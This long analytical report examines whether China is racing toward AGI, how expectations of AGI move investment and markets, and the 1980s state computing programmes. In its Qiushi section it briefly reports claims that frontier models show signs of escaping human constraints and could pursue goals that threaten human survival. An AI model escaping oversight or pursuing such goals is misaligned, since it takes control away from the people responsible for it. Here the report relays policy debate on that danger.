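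Many Chinese researchers favour a different route to AGI, in which AI learns by acting in the physical world. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a study by Qian from spring 2026, collects their views. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then giving it hands and feet so that it can act, observe what happens and learn from the result. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, also thinks that AI needs a body to understand the physical world. Robots learn more slowly than software, so if these researchers are right about what AGI requires, it is further off than most American executives believe. Qian suspects that the theory became attractive partly because China is short of chips and the theory gives its factories a larger role.

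The companies' work on software looks more like that of American laboratories, which mostly hope to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces better AI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and Qian warned that Western analysts were looking for a term that Chinese researchers had no reason to use.

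They have since used such words more freely. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the year's biggest trend in AI. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). By November, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

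So at least the leading Chinese companies no longer care only about applications. It is harder to tell whether they are racing. Automated coding pays for itself whatever a company believes about AGI, and none of these statements shows a company taking less care in order to reach AGI before an American rival. It seems to jacquesthibs that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, although Wu is an obvious exception. The distinction matters because it is much easier to imagine a decisive strategic advantage coming from superintelligence than from AGI.

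### What the Chinese government plans

The Chinese government's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. It aims to spread the use of AI across industries, much as the 2015 Internet+ plan did for the internet. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". Officials at China's top economic planning body have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little in China of the American "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and begins a new era.

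In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing to AGI and that the real race was between American companies. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made it a national target. Earlier that year, a Chinese vice-premier had rejected "unrestrained international competition" in AI.

Part of this case has weakened, because China's 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, includes AGI as a goal. In Qian's translation, the government undertook to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". "Explore" is a cautious verb, however, and AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

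Some analysts play down the passage because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Qian accepts that reading for 2017 but not for 2026, because the plan's next sentence concerns "general-purpose large models", which have their own name and a separate track. Other usage supports Qian. Fan Yaolin's *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026) ("What kind of AGI do we need"), a November newspaper essay by a researcher at an industry ministry centre, puts the English letters "AGI" right after the Chinese term. Fan wants AGI that people can trace, restrain and correct, and thinks that both those who chase benchmarks and those who call for a pause worry too much about the level of capability. The essay clearly refers to AGI, but it hardly calls for reaching it first.

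There are other signs of official interest. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning, a professor who describes AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring embodied routes to AGI. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Party is not indifferent to AGI, because the state builds compute centres and funds research while expecting companies to put the breakthroughs to use at scale. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

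How China's government allocates its scarce compute is better evidence of whether it is racing toward AGI than the language it uses. China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a government determined to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to concentrate them in one or two companies. Transformer reports no concerted move to do this. This evidence is limited because a state that expected AGI to come from robots would have less reason to pool its chips, and a secret programme might escape notice. According to ChinaTalk, nobody has a confident estimate of how much AI compute China has, because satellites can photograph a data centre but not the chips inside it. China also kept its nuclear weapons and satellite programme secret in its early years. Four ChinaTalk contributors gave chances of between 10% and 45% that Beijing would keep its first Mythos-level model for government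 use and release only a weakened version.

So far Beijing has let companies release their best models for free. Zhou notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the full weights of their leading models in 2026, although Anthropic had suggested in May that Chinese laboratories were moving away from openness. ChinaTalk saw no sign of close official scrutiny before the release of Kimi K3. A state that feared losing a race to AGI would be unlikely to let its rival have these models for free. Beijing may change course, since Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. But they could have reasons other than a race, such as fear that hackers would use the models against China.

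Official writing from the second half of 2026 keeps to the older priorities. At a conference in July, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026), from 26 November, is about smart vehicles, factory robots and driverless mining trucks. In June the Party periodical Red Flag Manuscript had published a franker essay by Yang Jianlei, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"). Yang called AI a new "production tool", admitted that China still depended on others for high-end training chips, and wanted China to abandon the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity. Yang also wanted China to stop following and start leading, so preferring applications doesn't mean being content with second place.

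China's armed forces do use the language of a race. China Military Online's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026) ("Striving to be first on the track of intelligent warfare") urges soldiers to seize time and opportunity from their opponents, and warns that anyone who falls even slightly behind will find it hard to catch up. This warning clearly implies that being first brings a lasting benefit. But the article is about drones, data links, command systems and training, and does not discuss AGI. China could be in an arms race over military AI without trying to be the first to build AGI.

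### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

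The translation is somewhat uncertain. Qing Yuan wrote 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Yu Huashen's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), an August column on existential risk, uses the more literal 智能爆炸 ("explosion") for the idea that automated researchers could compress ten years of progress into one. The choice of word matters less because Qing Yuan also writes of advanced agents that keep evolving by themselves, and describes the danger that Western researchers associate with an intelligence explosion.

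The warning takes up one sentence of a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan treats all of these as cross-border dangers that no country can manage alone. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) and gave the remedies separately in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). They include red lines, permanent human control, and cooperation that begins with less sensitive matters such as climate warnings and disease monitoring. The website also asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and to stop applying the idea of national security too broadly, but it does not ask anyone to slow down or speed up.

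Some Chinese specialists propose a similar limit for self-improving systems. Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in November that AI may improve itself but must not approve its own evolution, according to Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) ("How to draw boundaries for AI agents"). Fang would allow much of the research the laboratories want to do, but people would decide whether each step goes ahead.

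The *Qiushi* article undermines the assumption that Beijing sees AI only as an industrial technology. It shows that somebody with access to the Party's main theoretical journal takes runaway AI seriously, though readers may reasonably treat it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A government that takes this risk seriously might conclude that it must build AGI first, or that nobody should build it without controls. Qing Yuan leans toward the second conclusion, as did the two presidents when they discussed joint guardrails that same week. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Qian quotes, had feared the first. In December 2025, Ball was glad that China did not seem convinced about AGI, and he warned that a country that came to the idea late would find it harder to catch up.

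## How expectations of AGI attract private investment

An investor who expects AGI soon, and thinks whoever builds it first will keep most of the profit, can reasonably fund work that would otherwise look far too expensive. This reasoning probably explains some of the money that frontier laboratories have raised. But investors have reacted more visibly to working models and sales than to forecasts, and one AGI project with a bold forecast but no impressive product raised little.

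### How a winner-take-all prize changes the decision

Imagine two laboratories, A and B, that have each spent $30 billion. Assume that a laboratory's chance of reaching AGI first equals its share of their combined spending, so each has a 50% chance. B's backers then add $15 billion. A has now spent $30 billion of the $75 billion total, so its chance falls to 40%. A's backers must decide whether to add $15 billion to restore its 50% chance.

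Suppose that AGI will bring total profits of $200 billion. If the market is shared, the first laboratory might earn $110 billion and the second $90 billion, so coming first is worth an extra $20 billion. If laboratory A matched laboratory B's spending, its chance of coming first would rise by ten percentage points. That would add only $2 billion to A's expected profit, which is too little to justify the investment.

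If the winner takes everything, coming first is worth an extra $200 billion. The same ten points now add $20 billion, and matching B is worth the $15 billion it costs. In general, the backers should pay when

Δp × (W − L) > C

where Δp is the increase in the chance of coming first, W is the profit from coming first, L is the profit from coming second, and C is the cost. AGI is worth $200 billion in total in both versions. The decision flips because the gap between first and second has grown.

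The example so far assumes the backers are certain that AGI will arrive. If they thought it only 50% likely, the expected gain from matching would halve to $10 billion and they would refuse. They need to think AGI at least 75% likely, so a forecast can affect their decision. A bigger prize can too, since at 50% a prize of $400 billion brings the expected gain back to $20 billion. Someone raising money for AGI may therefore do better to describe an enormous prize than to argue that success is likely, because even a 1% chance of winning $10 trillion has an expected value of $100 billion.

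The backers could also wait a year to find out whether AGI is feasible. In the shared market they would lose little by waiting, because even the second-place laboratory earns $90 billion. If the winner takes everything and the race might be close, they could lose the whole prize by waiting, so they have a reason to invest before they know.

Once A matches B, each has spent $45 billion and again has a 50% chance. Their backers have together spent another $30 billion without improving their odds, though AGI may arrive sooner as a result.

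Real investors can avoid this contest. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor with equal stakes in A and B would gain nothing by helping one catch the other. Investors can also buy shares in a chipmaker such as Nvidia, which earns money whichever laboratory wins. Spending also affects the chance of success less predictably than the example assumes, since a laboratory may outspend its rivals and still miss the important idea.

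### Promises that become obligations

Sociologists were studying how promises about technology raise money long before AGI attracted much investment. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements, and used the worldwide race for high-definition television as one example. A vague promise helps engineers or founders get money for a project with more specific goals. Once they accept the money, they have to pursue those goals, and whatever they achieve supports the next promise.

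This work grew into a field called the sociology of expectations. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup et al., 2006), which van Lente co-wrote, introduced the field to a wider academic audience. Nerlich (2017) writes in a blog post that these scholars are less interested in whether anyone keeps a promise than in what people do because of it. If enough investors, regulators and users act on a picture of the future, they may help bring it about. Nerlich quotes another article van Lente co-wrote, which describes expectations as "building mutually binding obligations and agendas".

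AI companies have taken on very large obligations of this kind. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic made these commitments because it expected demand for AI to grow, and it now needs that growth to pay for them. Its suppliers have a similar interest in that growth, since they will build data centres on the strength of its contracts.

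The sociology of expectations explains how a promise that has attracted money can keep a project going, but it is less helpful for predicting which promises will attract money.

### "Deep hype" and the value of being vague

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why AGI in particular has attracted so much investment. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes the promise "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so investors never have to admit that it has failed. Ordinary hype, by contrast, gathers around a product or a breakthrough and fades when the product disappoints.

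Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. A company can also raise money by warning of extinction, because the warning lets it present itself as a responsible guardian of the technology.

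Forecasts about AGI give investors a reason to hurry and, if nothing happens, a reason to keep waiting. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and by January 2025 he was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that failure is harder to recover from when a technology is narrowly defined, as insulin is.

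This is a theoretical argument, based on statements by people who lead or promote AGI work. Belsunces Gonçalves does not compare the funding of vague and precise projects, or track what investors did after a forecast date passed. The main financial evidence is that Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, although AGI had no agreed definition. Both deals fit the theory, but they would also make sense if investors had been impressed by ChatGPT.

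The vagueness of the term AGI can't explain why the largest investments came only after ChatGPT, because its meaning was as unsettled in 2012 as in 2023. Definite dates haven't always deterred investors, either. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecast a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Google bought DeepMind about three years later.

OpenCog, the open-source project that Ben Goertzel hoped an "AGI Sputnik moment" would fund, forecast human-level AGI by 2021 but never attracted large funding. It lacked a product that impressed people outside the field. Investors passed it over for years before 2021, while the forecast could still have come true. This weakens one possible defense of the deep-hype theory, that a fixed date made OpenCog's promise too easy to check.

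OpenAI had wealthy backers before it had any results. Elon Musk agreed to support it in 2015 after private emails about AGI and Google. A forecast of AGI and fear of a rival can therefore be enough to start a laboratory if the founder knows wealthy people. OpenCog and OpenAI differed in their connections, their technical approach and the decade when they did most of their work, and no single difference can account for the gap in their funding.

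Vagueness about AGI probably helped AGI companies attract investors with very different hopes, and kept any single failure from being decisive. Belsunces Gonçalves's repeated claim that AGI is "almost entirely speculative" is outdated, because investors can and do check Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

### Talk and demonstration after ChatGPT

People had talked about AGI for years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let anyone try a capable chatbot, which makes it possible to compare the effects of talk and demonstration. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how many of the tasks done by each company's workers generative AI might affect. A portfolio that bought shares in highly exposed companies and bet against those with little exposure earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. A later version of the paper, *The Labor Impact of Generative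 AI on Firm Values* (2024), puts the return at 0.44% a day.

Such a fast response suggests that investors learned something from the product that they had not learned from years of forecasts. But the companies that gained were those whose existing staff could use AI or be replaced by it, as one would expect if investors were thinking about labour costs. The response is therefore weak evidence about whether they expected AGI.

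After ChatGPT came out, executives' quarterly calls with investors also contained more than five times as many sentences about AI, according to *AI Hype or Reality?* by Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025). *A trillion dollars race* is an event study of American companies that mentioned ChatGPT in official filings between January and May 2023. Their shares moved by statistically significant amounts beyond what the market would predict, and technology companies consistently gained. It is hard to tell whether investors were responding to the mention itself or to a real plan the company was announcing.

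A Chinese study, *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), separates the two better. It looks at companies that ranked high for AI rhetoric and low for real investment even before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, they talked even more about AI and invested relatively less, compared with other companies in their industries. Some companies evidently saw an advantage in talking about AI without investing in it. However, they were mostly selling an association with AI rather than a chance of being first to AGI.

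Nobody can measure the effect of executives' statements about AGI as directly, because OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic's have traded only since November 2026. Such statements also tend to come with other news. The jump in Alibaba's shares in 2025, for instance, also followed news of growth in its cloud business.

Bond prices offer a less direct test, because government bonds have no special connection to AI companies. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), theory predicts that long-term real interest rates will rise if investors expect AI to bring vast abundance or extinction, because either would give them less reason to save. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined American government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They grouped the releases by whether the expected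 arrival of AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved earlier or later afterward.

Bond yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around model releases that had brought forward the forecast date of AGI. Investors therefore seem to have treated these releases as news about the whole economy, and the link with AGI forecasts makes this the best evidence that expectations of AGI affect financial markets at all.

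The direction of the change doesn't fit a market that is growing excited about an AGI boom, though. On the simplest economic model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, such as AI making wealthy people richer, so that they save more and push up the price of safe bonds, but they can't tell which is right. Their study also concerns belief in AI's effects on the economy, and an investor could hold that belief without expecting one company to win.

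*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares closely tied to AI did especially well around the release of new models, but that an important part of their extra return built up gradually in other weeks. Earnings reports, spending plans and talk about AI could each have contributed to this gradual gain.

### Where the venture money went

Start-up funding rose more slowly than share prices. AI start-ups raised a record $83 billion in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. They raised $55.6 billion in 2023, a third less than in 2021, and $101 billion in 2024, according to Crunchbase figures in Tech Brew's *AI startups had a blockbuster year in 2024* (2025).

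AI took a larger share of a shrinking market. Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (2023) reports that AI was receiving one in four American venture dollars by September 2023, more than double its share a year earlier. In 2024, funding for AI start-ups grew by about $45 billion while funding for all start-ups grew by only $10 billion, so funding for other start-ups must have fallen by roughly $35 billion. Investors were moving money to AI from other technologies, or at least choosing AI when they had less to spend.

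If investors believed that one laboratory would capture all the gains from AGI, they would put most of their money into the few likely winners. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) offers some evidence of this, citing a finding that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. But frontier models need expensive data centres, so the laboratories that build them would have large funding rounds whatever investors believed. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found that American venture capital shifted toward smaller and more frequent investments after ChatGPT, which helped more new companies to form. Those investors were presumably betting on many uses of AI rather than on a single winner.

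### What DeepSeek did to share prices

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model about as good at mathematical and scientific reasoning as OpenAI's o1. Customers paid $2.19 for a million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. One estimate put the cost of training R1's underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, though later analyses questioned DeepSeek's claims about cost.

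The model came out on 20 January, but share prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after analysts had studied it and people had started using it. Taboga calculates that Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% in that time, while Amazon's and Meta's rose slightly. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026).

Investors sold Nvidia shares but kept their shares in some of its largest customers. They seem to have concluded that good AI would need fewer chips than they had thought, which is how one would value a business that depends on costs and sales. If they had been thinking mainly of a winner-take-all race, one might have expected Nvidia to gain, because a strong new rival would push American laboratories to buy more chips, as B's funding pushed A's backers to spend.

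Nvidia's quarterly revenue nevertheless rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga argues that this happened because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Racing between laboratories could also have raised demand for chips, and the revenue figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes. DeepSeek did not deter OpenAI's backers either, whose $40 billion funding round came about three months later.

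The market reacted differently to Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot released in July 2026 at prices closer to those of other leading models. Nvidia fell only 4.6%. Moonshot's Chinese competitors fell the most, Zhipu by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%. Futures tied to the value of OpenAI fell 5.0% and those tied to Anthropic fell 1.8%, although few people trade these contracts and their prices may be unreliable.

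Taboga points out that Alibaba and Tencent hardly suffered, even though they build similar models, because they also have cloud services, distribution and many customers. This pattern suggests competition for customers more than a race to AGI, in which a big sales force would help little. The comparison is rough because both releases came during an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a wider fall in chip shares and to the war between the United States and Iran.

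### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner built an investment business on a forecast of AGI. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that companies would spend vast sums on chips, data centres and power to reach it. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund with the same name, which reportedly peaked near $45 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *Situational Awareness Stock Portfolio* (2026).

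Like Goertzel, Aschenbrenner stood to gain from persuading others. Investors who believed the essays might put money into the fund, or buy the shares it held and raise their price. Because the essays made an unusually specific case, the fund's early success is another reason to doubt that AGI has to stay vague to attract money.

In July 2026 the fund nearly collapsed. It had borrowed to increase its bets on AI, and when prices fell its lenders demanded more collateral. It sold a large part of its listed shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports a loss of 65% after fees in the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. These figures imply that the fund had grown more than fivefold in the first half of the year. By early August it had returned to the market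 with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, 2026).

The fund was betting on what other investors would pay for AI companies, so neither the rise nor the fall in July shows whether the AGI forecast was right. Because the fund had borrowed money, it could have gone bankrupt even if the forecast later came true. Aschenbrenner has since told investors that the fund will accept volatility but never "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong".

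### What the money rests on in late 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) calls this the biggest such offering of all time. By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI remains private, so most of its figures come from leaks.

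| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | $17 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion a year at the November rate |
| **Recent growth** | 47% over the previous quarter | Roughly none in two months |
| **Operating loss, third quarter** | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| **Funds available** | $146.6 billion in September, including a credit line | $130 billion |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that holders can convert into shares. Its operating loss came mainly from renting compute at short notice, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, it made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue. OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and at that rate its $130 billion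 would last just under three years.

By a rough calculation, five-sixths of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation depends on growth. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion of revenue and about $10 billion of adjusted profit. If investors paid 25 times that profit, a generous price for a company that had stopped growing, Anthropic would be worth about $255 billion, a sixth of its valuation.

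Growth on that scale would not necessarily require AGI. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies for investors, calculated that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. It would also have to keep 40% to 50% of that revenue after the direct costs of providing its services. Revenue would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year from its present level. It grew almost that much in the third quarter alone, so an investor could think this possible without expecting more than better versions of today's models.

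If the revenue needed rises in proportion to the valuation, the offer price of $1.5 trillion requires roughly $540 billion to $700 billion in revenue in 2030, and the early December price requires about $780 billion to $1 trillion. To earn that much, Anthropic's models would probably have to do a large part of the world's paid office work. This is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, so at these valuations investment based on future sales can't be separated from investment based on AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly went further and agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

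Investors' treatment of OpenAI suggests that they care a lot about present sales. OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its valuation and the amount it wanted. Its revenue had been flat for two months after customers received GPT-6.2 poorly. Backers who cared only about AGI could have ignored the flat revenue, though they might also have taken the weak model as a sign that OpenAI was falling behind.

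When reports of OpenAI's flat revenue moved the market on 4 December, investors seem to have worried more that demand for AI was weakening everywhere than that one company had moved closer to winning the race. Anthropic's shares barely changed, although OpenAI's trouble should have been good news for Anthropic if the race were winner-take-all. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. A difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive the day before accounts for some of the decline.

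## How the race claim moves government money and policy

Governments have reason to fear another country getting powerful AI first. In the 1980s this fear helped win public money for large computing programmes in the United States, Britain and Europe, after Japan announced one of its own. In the current contest with China, the race claim has had a clearer effect on American rules about chips and safety than on public budgets.

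### The alarm over Japan

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to develop "fifth generation" computers. The machines were meant to use many processors at once and reason by logic, so that a user could describe a problem without specifying how to solve it. Garvey (2020), in *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race*, describes the result as a global arms race in AI that lasted more than ten years.

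Much of the American alarm came from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who specialised in expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' knowledge of a narrow field. American AI research had lost much of its military funding in the 1970s, when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), Garvey argues that Feigenbaum hoped the threat of Japanese competition would raise money now that promises no longer did. When Japan announced the project in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum gave an invited speech praising it and calling for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could become "the dominant industrial power in the world" and called for a large American project in response.

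Garvey considers the threat empty, because the Japanese were doing basic research and had no plans for commercial products. The project was also small. It cost about $400 million over ten years, according to a 1992 New York Times story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. IBM alone spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used alarm about Japan to make its case to Congress, though its leaders did not share that alarm. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted the Strategic Computing Initiative because he thought chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for large advances. He and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies."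 *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, reports that Cooper said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for persuading Congress.

The argument won Cooper more support than he needed. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper wanted for the first year. President Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

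### What the programmes cost and produced

| Programme | Money | Aims | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fifth Generation** (Japan, from 1982) | $400 million over ten years | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Missed many of its goals, but trained hundreds or thousands of engineers |
| **Strategic Computing** (US, 1983–93) | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | Useful planning and speech software, but no general machine intelligence |
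| **Alvey** (UK, from 1983) | £350 million over five years | Chips, software, expert systems and better interfaces | Met most technical aims, with little commercial success |
| **ESPRIT, first phase** (Europe, 1984–88) | 1.5 billion ECU over five years | Technology to make European industry competitive | Closer cooperation in research, but a weak electronics industry |

DARPA promised Congress three applications of Strategic Computing: a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and software for planning battles. It cancelled the first two. The vehicle project struggled because nobody could write software that reliably turned camera data into a coherent picture of the surroundings. But the navy got two usable planning systems, and the work on speech recognition met or exceeded its 1983 goals. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that software for organising military transport, added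 later, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

Britain's Alvey programme was named after John Alvey, who led the inquiry that proposed it. The inquiry wanted the state to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused to pay more than half, saying that companies with so little of their own money at stake would lose interest (Hansard, 1983). In the end the government provided £200 million and industry £150 million (Elektor, *Computers of tomorrow*, 1986).

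Georghiou (2018), in *To every thing there is a season*, looks back on Alvey as one of its official evaluators. The programme built a large research community, but few British companies were willing or able to use the results. One project had to use British hardware when it could have had much better American hardware; somebody compared the two to a Trabant and a Ferrari. The programme had some delayed or indirect benefits, including a mobile communications project that helped Racal move towards launching Vodafone.

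The European Community's ESPRIT programme was broader, and a minister told Parliament that the Community would pay half of its budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the accounting currency that preceded the euro) (Hansard (1984)). Every project needed at least two companies from different member states, according to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks this kind of collaboration was the Japanese project's main effect abroad. Before then, European universities and companies had little contact with each other, even within one country.

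The European Court of Auditors later found that ESPRIT had failed to meet its industrial aim. Tech Monitor reports that Europe accounted for 34% of the world market for integrated circuits but supplied only 9%.

America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with several other programmes and the computer industry. But the industry had moved away from the kind of machine Japan was building, so the United States might have stayed ahead without a special programme.

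### What happened when the promises failed

Strategic Computing lost funding in 1986 mainly because Congress was trying to reduce the federal deficit. The administration had asked for $142 million for the programme that year, and DARPA ended up with $104 million to spend. Reagan had protected his missile defence programme from the cuts, which made them deeper for other military research. Strategic Computing therefore only partly fits the pattern people often see in AI funding, in which researchers promise too much, fail to deliver and lose their money.

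The programme's budget then recovered to a peak of $132 million in 1988, by which time it was becoming clear that machine intelligence would not arrive on schedule. DARPA moved much of the money to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for numerical problems, and let the original goal lapse without announcing that the programme had failed. Congress never demanded a proper account of the results. "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money," one participant had remarked at a conference as early as 1985.

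AI researchers did worse than computer designers. Roland and Shiman write that AI fell into another "AI winter", a period of low confidence and funding. Georghiou thinks disappointment with Britain's Alvey programme contributed to it. Stansell reports in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* that a British committee had asked for that amount to extend Alvey's work. Instead, funding shrank progressively from 1988, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*.

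By contrast, The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reports that ESPRIT got a $4 billion second phase, half of it paid for by companies, after a year of British opposition. It probably helped that ESPRIT also funded chips, office systems and factory automation in many countries, so it didn't depend on AI meeting expectations.

### American money since 2017

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

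In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for AI research, five times as much AI spending at the Pentagon, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This 2.25-fold rise was less than half of the increase the commission had in mind, and the sum was small compared with private spending on AI. The final amount can also differ greatly from the request, as it did for Strategic Computing in 1986.

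Some people who warned about China stood to gain from a larger military budget. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, made similar arguments and won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

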